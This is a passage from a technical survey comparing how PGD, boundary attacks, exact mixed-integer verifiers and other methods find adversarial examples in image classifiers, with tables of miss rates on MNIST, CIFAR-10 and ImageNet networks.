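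*Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) shows how much flatness helps an attack. It compares attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network and an adversarially trained one, which earlier work had found to have flatter boundaries. GeoDA and HopSkipJump did about equally well on the ordinary network. On the adversarially trained network, GeoDA, which relies more explicitly on flatness, found much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries. DeepFool needed perturbations 17 times as large on the adversarially trained network, but it took a median of two iterations instead of four.

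A curved loss doesn't imply a curved boundary, so label-only attacks need not be weakest on the images where curvature defeats PGD. In the smooth example above, the loss is curved enough to trap PGD, yet the boundary near the image is almost straight. At the boundary's closest point, its radius of curvature is about 800 times its distance from the centre. In the example with the gradient jump, the nearby boundary is exactly straight. A label-only attack that begins above the disc would have no trouble with either example.

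However, a boundary search can settle on a distant part of the boundary, depending on where it starts. Suppose that in the example with the jump it starts at (12, 0), which the model also misclassifies. Moving towards the centre, it meets the boundary at (10, 0). Here the boundary is a vertical line, and every neighbouring point on it is farther from the centre. An attack that accepts only moves that shorten the perturbation will stay there and return a distance of 10, when the true minimum is 0.9. To escape, it would have to jump 0.8 sideways in a single move, past the corner where the boundary turns back towards the image. HopSkipJump is proven only to converge to a stationary point, such as (10, 0).

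Boundary attacks that use gradients can fail in the same way. The first run of FAB starts at the clean image, where the gap is 1 and the gradient norm is 0.1, so it estimates that the boundary is 10 away. It then moves to (10, 0), which is on the boundary, and misses the adversarial example because, like PGD, it relied on the gradient at the centre.

Trying several starting points is a sensible precaution for boundary attacks too. It is especially useful in targeted attacks, where boundaries are often more sharply curved, according to Reza and colleagues. They tried the directions toward several pictures of the target class, rather than just one random picture, and kept the direction with the closest boundary point. Even a few pictures improved the attack significantly.

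## Searching for the true worst case with restarts and exact solvers

To count how often PGD misses an adversarial example, one has to know which images have one within the perturbation budget. Researchers have tried to find out by running PGD from so many starting points that it should overlook very little, or by using an exact solver that can rule out every point within the budget. The solver takes far more computing time but gives certain answers.

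### A hundred thousand restarts

The best-known argument for trusting PGD comes from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. For several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD at 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around the image and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. In both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers.

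The runs reached different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height. This is the basis for the conjecture that other first-order attacks would reach different peaks from PGD, but not much higher ones. If so, a network trained to resist PGD would resist every attack that relies on gradients alone. Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against attackers with limited computing power.

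The same experiments show that PGD can find adversarial examples in some cases where the loss is far from linear across the perturbation budget. Some of the adversarial perturbations it found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so the linear approximation predicted that they would lower the loss.

Similar losses from 100,000 restarts don't prove that PGD has found the worst case. If PGD fails from that many independent random starts, one can be 95% confident that a single start succeeds less than 3 times in 100,000. Further restarts are then unlikely to help, but the ball may still contain an adversarial example. With the gradient jump in 100 dimensions, for instance, restarts would all give the same wrong result. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks may exist, and claim only that first-order methods have trouble finding them.

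Random starts also resemble one another, because independent changes to many pixels largely cancel out. In 100,000 random starts on an MNIST image with a budget of 0.3, the largest shift in average brightness would be only about 0.03 (ignoring the limits on pixel values), although the budget allows a shift of 0.3. PGD moves away from its starting point, but that point determines which peaks of the loss it can reach.

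Concentrated losses don't even mean that restarts are useless. When the typical peak is close to the decision boundary, a small difference in height decides whether the label changes. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
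| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The strongest of these attacks fooled the network on 9.5% of the test images, and the weakest, a single run of 40 steps, on 5.6%. The single run therefore missed at least 41% of the images on which a longer PGD attack succeeded. If a boundary attack is compared with one short PGD run, many of the examples PGD misses will be ones that more PGD would have found. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and other settings made no significant further difference.

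### Better starting points

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, tested the conjecture by changing where PGD starts. Their interval attack looks for a promising part of the ball before it runs PGD:

1. It draws a small box around the current image and calculates two parallel linear functions that enclose the network's output everywhere in the box.
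2. It widens the box until these bounds can no longer rule out a misclassification inside it, or until the box reaches about half the budget.
3. It takes a step along the slope that the two functions share, which Wang and colleagues call the interval gradient, and clips the result to the budget.
4. If several such steps haven't changed the label, it runs ordinary PGD from the point it has reached.

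Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the output always lies between 2x and 2x + 3. The interval gradient is 2, even though the true output rises and falls between those lines. Unlike an ordinary gradient, the interval gradient can reflect a ReLU unit that switches on some distance away, provided the box extends past the switching point. But the bounds loosen as the box grows, which makes the interval gradient too crude to finish the search, so the attack uses PGD for the last stage.

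Wang and colleagues repeated the 100,000-restart experiment on two MNIST images. PGD found no adversarial example for either image, and its final losses were concentrated between 0 and 1, as in the original experiment. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave a similarly narrow distribution. From the same 100,000 starts, the interval attack found more than 50,000 adversarial examples, many of them with much higher losses. The researchers chose the two images at random from those on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded, so the images are not typical. They still show that the losses from many restarts can be concentrated well below the true maximum.

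For a sense of how common this is, Wang and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained networks on 1,024 random MNIST images with a budget of 0.3:

| Network | PGD success rate | Interval attack success rate | Smallest possible share of the interval attack's successes that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 512 units | 39.2% | 56.2% | 30% |
| Five hidden layers of 2,048 units | 34.4% | 44.4% | 23% |
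| Mądry and colleagues' public convolutional network | 7.2% | 11.6% | 38% |

The last column follows from the difference between the success rates. It is a minimum because PGD may also have succeeded on images where the interval attack failed. (Wang and colleagues put the average relative improvement over PGD at 47%. That figure includes a gain of 38% for the second network, where the success rates imply 29%, so the average should be about 45%.)

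On the first two networks, PGD ran for as long as the interval attack, about 7,200 iterations on one and 42,000 on the other, so a lack of time can't explain those gaps, though a poor step size or loss might. The result for the public network is less convincing, because ordinary restarts might close much of the gap between 7.2% and 11.6%. Mądry and colleagues' own attack, with 100 steps and 20 starts, had already raised the error rate of a network with the same design to 10.7%, including the 1.2% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

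Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on what counts as a first-order attack. Wang and colleagues call their attack first-order because it uses no second derivatives. But the interval gradient is not the gradient of the loss at any particular image, and calculating it requires the network's weights, so a defender of the conjecture could say that it never covered such attacks. The evidence against the practical advice drawn from the conjecture is stronger, because PGD itself finds the missing examples when another method supplies the starting point.

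### Writing a network as a mixed-integer program

A better attack can show that PGD missed something, but not how much both attacks missed. Measuring that requires a complete verifier, a solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built one for ReLU networks. Most of the problem is already linear. Each layer computes weighted sums, and the ℓ∞ budget just says that every pixel must stay within ε of its original value. Without the ReLU units, finding the worst perturbation would be a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. To include a ReLU unit, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 and records which side of zero the unit's input is on. If the input z must lie between a negative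 number l and a positive number u, then the output y equals max(0, z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

When a is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z. A problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is called a mixed-integer linear program. The solver searches for an image within the budget that gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one.

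Solvers usually start by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this looser problem has no solution, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, treats a = 0 and a = 1 as separate cases, and repeats the procedure within each case. It continues until it has found an adversarial example or excluded every case.

This search can't fail for the reasons PGD does. The gradient jumps where a switches between 0 and 1, and the solver considers both values. Vanishing gradients don't affect the solver either, because it doesn't follow gradients.

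The number of cases the solver may have to check can double with every added unit. Tjeng and colleagues reduced it by first calculating bounds on each unit's input. A unit that is always on or always off within the perturbation budget needs no binary variable. In a small convolutional network with 4,804 units, an average of only 121 units per image needed one, and for over 95% of images the solver didn't have to split any unit into cases. Each image took 3.5 seconds on average. That network had been trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is called certified training. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture averaged 546 units that needed a binary variable and took 136 seconds per image.

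### Counting the misses

For the small convolutional network with certified training, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial error of exactly 4.38% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, while PGD gave an estimate of 4.11%. Adversarial error is the share of test images that the model gets wrong when an attacker can use any perturbation within ε, or 100% minus the true robust accuracy.

These two numbers look closer than they should because both include the 189 of 10,000 test images (1.89%) that the network misclassifies without any attack. Another 249 images have an adversarial example within the budget. PGD found one for 222 of them and missed 27, a miss rate of 11%. We can subtract 222 from 249 to count the misses because the solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded.

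The last column below shows the same calculation for all the networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested. Where the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images, the true figure is known only to lie within a range.

| Dataset, network and training | ε | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under PGD | True adversarial error | PGD miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
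| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7–8% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
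| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

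*The miss rate is the share of correctly classified images with an adversarial example within the budget for which PGD found none.*

PGD missed some adversarial examples in every network. In the small convolutional networks, the miss rate rose steadily with the budget, from 11% to 43%. But the networks also differed, since each was trained at the same budget used to attack it.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison, in which the rise did not recur. They ran Tjeng and colleagues' code with a limit of one hour per image, on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. For the networks with certified training, the solver finished every image. Their figures imply miss rates of 10%, 12%, 12% and 9% at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The networks at the two largest budgets mislabel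 39% and 68% of clean images, so they are weak evidence either way. Still, a larger budget doesn't automatically make PGD miss a larger share.

For ordinary and adversarially trained networks, Salman and colleagues got much less definite answers. On an adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the solver raised the error only from PGD's 15.86% to 16.25%, but it left 18% of all test images undecided, so PGD's miss rate could be anything from 3% to 60%. On an ordinary network at ε = 0.05, the solver added nothing to PGD's 53.37% and left 41% of the images undecided. Nobody knows how many of the undecided images are robust, and they are the ones the solver had the most trouble with, so the small number of additional finds doesn't prove that PGD found nearly everything.

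A complete verifier that runs out of time can find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial solver with GLPK, a free one, the verifier timed out on almost 4% of images. It found adversarial examples, or images the network already misclassified, for 3.50% of the test set, compared with 4.11% for PGD.

Faster verifiers can't take the place of exact solvers, because they analyze a simpler approximation of the network that covers every possible output and some impossible ones. They can prove that an image is safe, but a failure to prove it doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Salman and colleagues used such verifiers to calculate a distance within which an image is certainly safe. For ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the smallest adversarial perturbation that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times that distance. Most of this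 difference could come from the verifier's approximation. On small networks where Tjeng and colleagues knew the true minimum perturbation, the best safe distance from such verifiers in the ℓ∞ norm was less than half that minimum.

So the clear counts of PGD's misses come mainly from networks whose training made them easy to verify. People most often use PGD to test adversarially trained networks, but among these, only the small one with two hidden layers has an exact miss rate, which is 12%.

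### Misses near the edge of the budget

An exact solver can also measure the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example, which may help explain why PGD fails. For the four small convolutional networks with certified training, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable MNIST images by this distance, in steps of 0.01, and calculated how often PGD succeeded in each group from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was much closer than ε, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε.

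Their explanation is that PGD succeeds if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, meaning the set of points from which the search ends at one. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the clean image, adversarial examples probably fill a good part of the ball and have large basins. If it is almost ε away, they fill only a small region at the ball's edge.

PGD misses a small misclassified region only if the gradient has the wrong sign for some pixels during the search. If the margin were exactly linear, every step would move each pixel in the right direction and the search would end at the best corner of the ball, however small the misclassified region there. When an image has adversarial examples well inside the budget, PGD can still find one despite some wrong signs. But when the nearest one is at 0.099 and the budget is 0.1, nearly every pixel that matters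 has to end up at its limit on the correct side, so a slight nonlinearity might be enough to make PGD fail.

Among images whose nearest adversarial example was equally far away, PGD still did worse on networks trained for a larger budget. Another measurement by Tjeng and colleagues suggests a possible reason. In the small convolutional network trained for ε = 0.1, the number of ReLU units that they couldn't prove always on or always off rose abruptly once the allowed change exceeded 0.102. It didn't rise abruptly in two other networks trained for about the same budget. Certified training seems to have pushed the points at which many units switch just past the edge of the training budget. This would make the network close to linear around the clean image and much less so near the edge, where the hardest adversarial examples are. But the calculation shows only which units might switch, and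 it doesn't establish that they cause PGD to fail.

Misses near the edge of the budget affect robust accuracy more than distance estimates. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget wrongly counts each of these images as robust. But if PGD fails at a budget of 0.1 and would succeed at 0.105, its estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example is only slightly too long. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie close to the budget, which would make the network look robust when tested with PGD even though it was still vulnerable.

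### One missed digit

PGD missed an adversarial example for the 1,365th image in the MNIST test set, a handwritten "eight". Ten PGD runs of 200 steps each, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, failed to change the label given by a medium-sized network with certified training. A mixed-integer solver found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a "two".

Plotting the loss on the plane through the clean image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's answer suggests two likely reasons PGD missed the solver's answer. The first is that the misclassified region fills only a corner of the allowed area. The second is that PGD uses a fixed step size, so it overshoots, the projection pulls it back, and the search bounces between the edges of the area without settling in the corner. Shrinking the steps would help, and Auto-PGD later did this.

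Over a large part of the ball, the gradient also leads towards PGD's inferior solution instead of the corner with the adversarial example. Smaller steps wouldn't help a search that starts there, because it would follow the same misleading slope more accurately. This is much closer to the failures that curvature and gradient jumps cause in theory. However, the plot covers only two of the image's 784 dimensions and doesn't show whether the slope changes gradually or at sharp borders between regions.

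Results for other networks trained by the same method give only an upper bound on how common such misses are. With ten restarts of 200 steps each, PGD missed adversarial examples for at most 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, or about 10% of the vulnerable images. At ε = 0.4, the upper bound is 34% of the vulnerable images. The true numbers may be much lower, because the count treats any image that the verifier couldn't prove safe as vulnerable.

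### An attack by semidefinite programming

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, took an approach between PGD and exact search. Their attack is for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where the margin of one wrong class over the correct class is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, the margin is a linear function plus a weighted sum of absolute values. The absolute values with negative weights cause no difficulty, because they make the function curve downwards and so create no extra peaks. For those with positive weights, the attack uses the identity

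|z| = max over −1 ≤ t ≤ 1 of t·z

The problem then contains products of two unknowns, t and the change in a pixel. The attack replaces each unknown with a vector and each product with an inner product. This produces a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem in which every local maximum is also a global maximum, so the search can't get stuck at a worse solution. To turn the solution back into an image, the attack combines the vectors with a random vector to get one number for each pixel, repeats this many times and keeps the best result.

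The random step can produce a perturbation that exceeds the budget, so Awasthi and colleagues solved the program with a much smaller budget, only 7% of the real one in their main experiment. Unlike the mixed-integer solver, the attack may therefore fail when an adversarial example exists. They prove no general guarantee of success for these networks, but if the maximum in the relaxed problem is negative, the wrong class being tested can't win within the corresponding budget.

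The researchers adversarially trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST at ε = 0.3, then randomly sampled test images on which PGD had succeeded and test images on which it had failed. The semidefinite attack succeeded on 297 of the 300 images where PGD had succeeded and on 244 of the 800 (about 30%) where it had failed. The true share of vulnerable images in the second group is probably higher, because each semidefinite program took about 200 seconds and the researchers tried only one wrong class per image, the one with the second-highest score.

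The 30% is a share of all the images on which PGD failed, many of which may have no adversarial example, so it isn't comparable with the miss rates in the table above. A second experiment, with a budget of only 0.01, allows a closer comparison. PGD succeeded on 138 test images, and the semidefinite attack succeeded on all of them. Awasthi and colleagues then ran the semidefinite attack on 100 of the images on which PGD had failed, choosing those with the smallest gap between the network's two highest scores. It succeeded on 45. PGD had therefore missed at least 45 vulnerable images, or 25% of the 183 known to be vulnerable.

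Such a high rate is surprising when no pixel moves by more than 0.01, because the slope has little room to change. Poor PGD settings are at least as likely an explanation as curvature. Repeating the attack with smaller steps, more restarts and a margin-based loss would help distinguish the two explanations.

### From a miss to a boundary attack

All of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2019, before Auto-PGD, and most use MNIST. The networks are small for image classification. The largest that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 107,496 ReLU units and mislabels 73% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The other CIFAR-10 network is more accurate, but it was tested with a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. Miss rates of 10% to 40% in such networks don't carry over to a modern classifier under a modern version of PGD. Still, each example is an image within the budget that the network gets wrong and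 that a particular PGD attack failed to find, and this is true regardless of statistics or how anyone defines a strong attack.

A boundary attack might not have found the examples PGD missed either. A mixed-integer solver can find a misclassified region however isolated it is, whereas a boundary attack may settle on a more distant part of the boundary. But when the missed example is near the edge of the budget, a boundary attack may benefit from starting outside the ball, where the misclassified region could be much larger than the part inside. The exact-solver studies don't show whether this happens in practice, because none of them ran a boundary attack on the images where PGD had missed an adversarial example.

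## Comparing attacks on the same images

Three papers by a group at McGill University compared PGD directly with the Boundary Attack, and their results differ. In the first, PGD was the strongest attack on every network. In the second, PGD failed on hundreds of images for which the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples. In the third, PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but some other attack found a closer one for the rest.

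### Three comparisons by one group

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, ran seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They tested three network designs, with and without several defences, and plotted the share of images each attack fooled against the size of the perturbation. PGD performed best on every network, using its ℓ2 version for ℓ2 distance and iterative FGSM for ℓ∞ distance, so the rest of the paper reports only PGD results. The Boundary Attack is slow and they ran it on only the first 1,000 test images, so the comparison wasn't quite even.

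The second paper introduced LogBarrier. Finlay and colleagues attacked undefended networks on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet. The ℓ2 attacks fooled these shares of the images:

| Network | ℓ2 budget | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack | LogBarrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 52.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN (shallow) | 0.47 | 86.6% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
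| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt (34 layers) | 0.47 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 90.0% | 74.9% | 48.8% | 98.4% |

On the ResNeXt, the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples for 996 images and PGD for 598, so PGD missed at least 398 images that had one. But on ImageNet, PGD found them for 450 images and the Boundary Attack for 244, so the Boundary Attack missed at least 206.

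In the third paper, Finlay and Oberman recorded which of four attacks found the adversarial example closest to each image, using undefended networks, adversarially trained networks, and networks trained with a penalty on large gradients. They reported that another attack came closer than PGD on a "significant portion" of images, but they gave no percentage and didn't break the result down by network.

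The second and third results are compatible, because an attack can find the closest adversarial examples on most images and still fail badly on a large minority. The networks also differed, and Finlay and Oberman say that PGD is very good at finding close examples when the gradients are not near zero.

The first two papers are harder to reconcile. Both used Foolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, at its default settings and stopped the Boundary Attack after 5,000 iterations. Both also attacked an undefended ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, though probably not the same trained copy. In 2018 PGD fooled 54% of images at a distance of 0.1, and in 2019 it fooled 60% at 0.47. If the two networks were similar, an almost fivefold increase in the allowed distance gained PGD only six points, which would mean that it found a very close example for about half the images and did poorly on the others. PGD's distances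 are consistent with this, with a median of 0.09 in 2018 and a mean of 0.69 in 2019. The Boundary Attack's mean in 2019 was 0.11, with a standard deviation of only 0.09.

At a distance of 0.1, then, the two attacks would perform about equally well, and the Boundary Attack would do better only at larger distances. The 2018 paper summarised robustness mainly by the median distance and the error rate at 0.1, and neither number depends much on the harder half of the images. But Finlay and colleagues based their ranking on the whole curves and did not mention that the curves crossed, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

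On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack's average perturbation was four times as long as LogBarrier's, probably because the attack was limited to 5,000 iterations. It searches with random steps, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual input size has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Starting far from the original image can't be the problem, because LogBarrier also starts from a noisy image and had the harder task of pushing the correct label out of the network's top five guesses.

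### What Carlini and Wagner's attack reveals

In the table above, the column for Carlini and Wagner's attack is the most useful for explaining PGD's failures. Like PGD, this attack starts at or near the clean image and follows gradients. On the ResNeXt, it succeeded on at least 306 of the 402 images on which PGD failed. So for most of the images PGD missed, an attacker didn't need to start on the wrong side of the boundary or search without gradients. Carlini and Wagner's attack differs from PGD in its margin-based loss, its update rule and its lack of a fixed budget, any of which could explain why it succeeded where PGD failed.

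The ℓ∞ results also suggest that PGD was performing worse than it should. Iterative FGSM fooled only 75.8% of images on the undefended ResNeXt at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues fooled 95.9% with only seven steps of PGD on an undefended CIFAR-10 network of a different design. Finlay and Oberman, taking the best of their attacks for each image, reached 98.9% on an undefended ResNeXt of the same design. Finlay and colleagues' LogBarrier paper also reports two different success rates for iterative FGSM on the undefended MNIST network at 0.3, 73.4% in one table and 62.5% in another.

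One experiment in the same paper shows how large a gap vanishing gradients can create. Finlay and colleagues rescaled the networks' scores to recreate the problem of the CIFAR-10 defence with the oversized scores: tiny gradients and an unchanged decision boundary. These are the shares of images fooled before and after the change:

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Iterative FGSM | LogBarrier |
|---|---|---|
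| MNIST, 0.3 | 62.5% → 32.9% | 94.8% → 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNeXt, 8/255 | 75.8% → 43.9% | 98.7% → 54.4% |

Iterative FGSM lost 30 points on one network and 32 on the other, although all the adversarial examples still existed. LogBarrier lost 44 points on CIFAR-10, so it must have missed adversarial examples for at least 443 of the 1,000 images. Finlay and colleagues write that LogBarrier overcomes this kind of masking easily, but that is true only of the MNIST result.

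### Typical images and hard images

The adversarially trained ResNeXt is closer to the networks that people actually test with PGD. Here the two attacks split the honours:

| Attack | Fooled at 4/255 | Fooled at 8/255 | Distance needed to fool 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 31.6% | 54.9% | 0.138 (about 35/255) |
| LogBarrier | 23.4% | 48.1% | 0.096 (about 24/255) |

Iterative FGSM fooled more images at the usual budget, yet LogBarrier needed a perturbation only 70% as large to fool nearly all of them. A made-up example with five images shows how this can happen. The distances are in units of 1/255:

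| Image | Iterative FGSM | LogBarrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 35 | 24 |

At a budget of 8/255, iterative FGSM fools the model on three of the five images and LogBarrier on two. To fool it on all five, iterative FGSM needs a budget of 35/255 and LogBarrier needs 24/255. LogBarrier finds closer adversarial examples for images 4 and 5, but both are outside the usual budget of 8/255. Adding LogBarrier would therefore not change the robust accuracy measured at that budget on these images.

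It is unclear whether the real network behaves like this. At 8/255, iterative FGSM fooled it on at least 68 images that LogBarrier missed. LogBarrier may have fooled it on no images that iterative FGSM missed, or on several hundred. LogBarrier's advantage is certain only at about 24/255, three times the usual budget.

There are good reasons to expect such a crossing. PGD relies on the slope of the loss, which is most informative when the boundary is near. For a hard image the boundary is farther away, and ω(ε), the possible error of the linear approximation, grows with distance. LogBarrier works close to the boundary for most of its run. But it starts from a single noisy image, which may lead it to a part of the boundary slightly farther away than necessary. It also minimises only an approximation of the largest pixel change. A small excess in distance matters most when the true distance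 is short.

Default settings could produce the same pattern. To attack at several budgets ε, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of length 2.5ε/100. These steps total 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the whole ball, 2ε wide, and still move some distance along its edge. If the step size doesn't grow with the budget, PGD may never reach the edge of a large ball, and it will then look weak on the images that require a large perturbation to fool the model.

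On an adversarially trained MNIST network, LogBarrier fooled 95.4% of images within the usual distance limit of 0.3, while iterative FGSM fooled 53.8%. Iterative FGSM therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 416 of the 1,000 images. LogBarrier needed a distance of 0.285 to fool 90% of the images, compared with 0.227 on the undefended network. Finlay and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had done little to increase the distance needed to fool nearly every image. That may be true of their network, which was unusually weak. The public MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still classifies about 88% of images correctly at 0.3 under the strongest attacks that others have tried on it.

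### The MNIST network that looked robust in ℓ2

That public network is the best-documented case of PGD missing adversarial examples that a boundary attack finds. Mądry and colleagues trained it with ℓ∞ PGD at a budget of 0.3 and also tested it with ℓ2 attacks. In an early version of their paper, they reported "quite good accuracy" even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which they considered large enough to confuse a person.

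In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the same network with several ℓ2 methods. PGD needed a median perturbation of 4.8 to cause a misclassification, and it left 88% of images correctly classified at a budget of 1.5. The Boundary Attack needed a median of 1.4 and left 37% correctly classified at the same budget.

They also scored each image by the attack that did best on it, which gave an accuracy of 35% at 1.5. The table below uses this combined score to show how many of the known vulnerable images each attack missed on three of their networks. One of these, the "binary" network, rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

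| Network | Accuracy under all ℓ2 attacks combined | Known vulnerable images that PGD missed | Known vulnerable images that the Boundary Attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 5% | 14% |
| Binary | 3% | 8% | 85% |
| PGD-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 35% | 83% | 3% |

*Calculated for an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, leaving out images that the network misclassifies without an attack.*

On the PGD-trained network, PGD found almost no adversarial examples that the Boundary Attack missed. Adding all the other attacks lowered accuracy only two points below the Boundary Attack's 37%, so PGD can have contributed at most those two points. On the ordinary network, PGD did better than the Boundary Attack. On the binary network, the Boundary Attack nearly always failed, probably because a small random step seldom changes any pixel after rounding, so the label gives the attack little information.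 PGD avoided this problem by calculating gradients as if there were no rounding.

The likely reason for PGD's failure on the third network is visible in its weights. Mądry and colleagues found that of the 32 filters in the first layer, training had left only three in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

max(0, αx − β)

for each pixel value x, with constants α and β. The output is zero until the pixel rises above the threshold β/α, and below the threshold so is the gradient with respect to that pixel. This is a sensible defence against ℓ∞ attacks. If the threshold is slightly above 0.3, no attacker with a budget of 0.3 can lift a black pixel over it. The network's accuracy does fall sharply just beyond 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues think may reflect thresholds tuned to the training budget.

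An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into a few pixels. A budget of 1.5 is enough to raise nine pixels by 0.5 each, since √9 × 0.5 = 1.5. But the gradient at the clean image doesn't show which black pixels to raise. Random starts don't help either, because they spread the perturbation over all 784 pixels. A typical pixel then moves by about 0.05 at a budget of 1.5 and by 0.16 at 4.5, both well below 0.3. The Boundary Attack starts from random noise, where about 70% of the pixels are already above 0.3. The real network here is much like the theoretical example with the gradient jump.

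Two other results from Schott and colleagues fit the explanation. One of their attacks changes as few pixels as possible, by any amount. It needed a median of four pixels to fool the PGD-trained network, compared with nine for the ordinary one, so training against small changes everywhere seems to have made the network more sensitive to large changes in a few places. They also repeated PGD with gradients estimated by changing each pixel a little and recording the effect, and accuracy at 1.5 stayed at 88%. The estimated gradients should have made the attack stronger if backpropagation had been returning wrong ones, so it seems that the true gradients were uninformative.

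In the later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues accept that PGD overestimated their network's ℓ2 robustness, and they show that a Boundary Attack of 2,000 steps does much better. They offer the threshold filters only as a potential cause. They still say the network resists ℓ2 attacks better than an ordinary one does, whereas Schott and colleagues write that its ℓ2 perturbations are as small as those of undefended networks. The measurements support Mądry and colleagues on this point. The median perturbation is 1.4 for their network and 1.1 for the ordinary one, and at a perturbation size of 1.5 their network's accuracy is 35%, compared with 8% for the ordinary one.

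In ℓ∞, the norm used for training, PGD was nearly as effective as all of Schott and colleagues' attacks combined. With a budget of 0.3, the model still classified 90% of images correctly under PGD and 88% under the combined attacks.

### A boundary attack against a tuned PGD

Brendel and colleagues gave PGD a much fairer chance when they introduced the Brendel–Bethge attack in 2019. They searched over a wide range of settings for the competing attacks and ran every attack five times on each of 1,000 images. They also included a version of PGD with Adam, an update rule that adapts the step for each pixel to the gradients seen so far. For each network they picked a budget at which the best attack would leave about 50% accuracy. The ℓ∞ attacks left these accuracies:

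| Network | ℓ∞ budget | PGD | PGD with Adam | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.33 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.15 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
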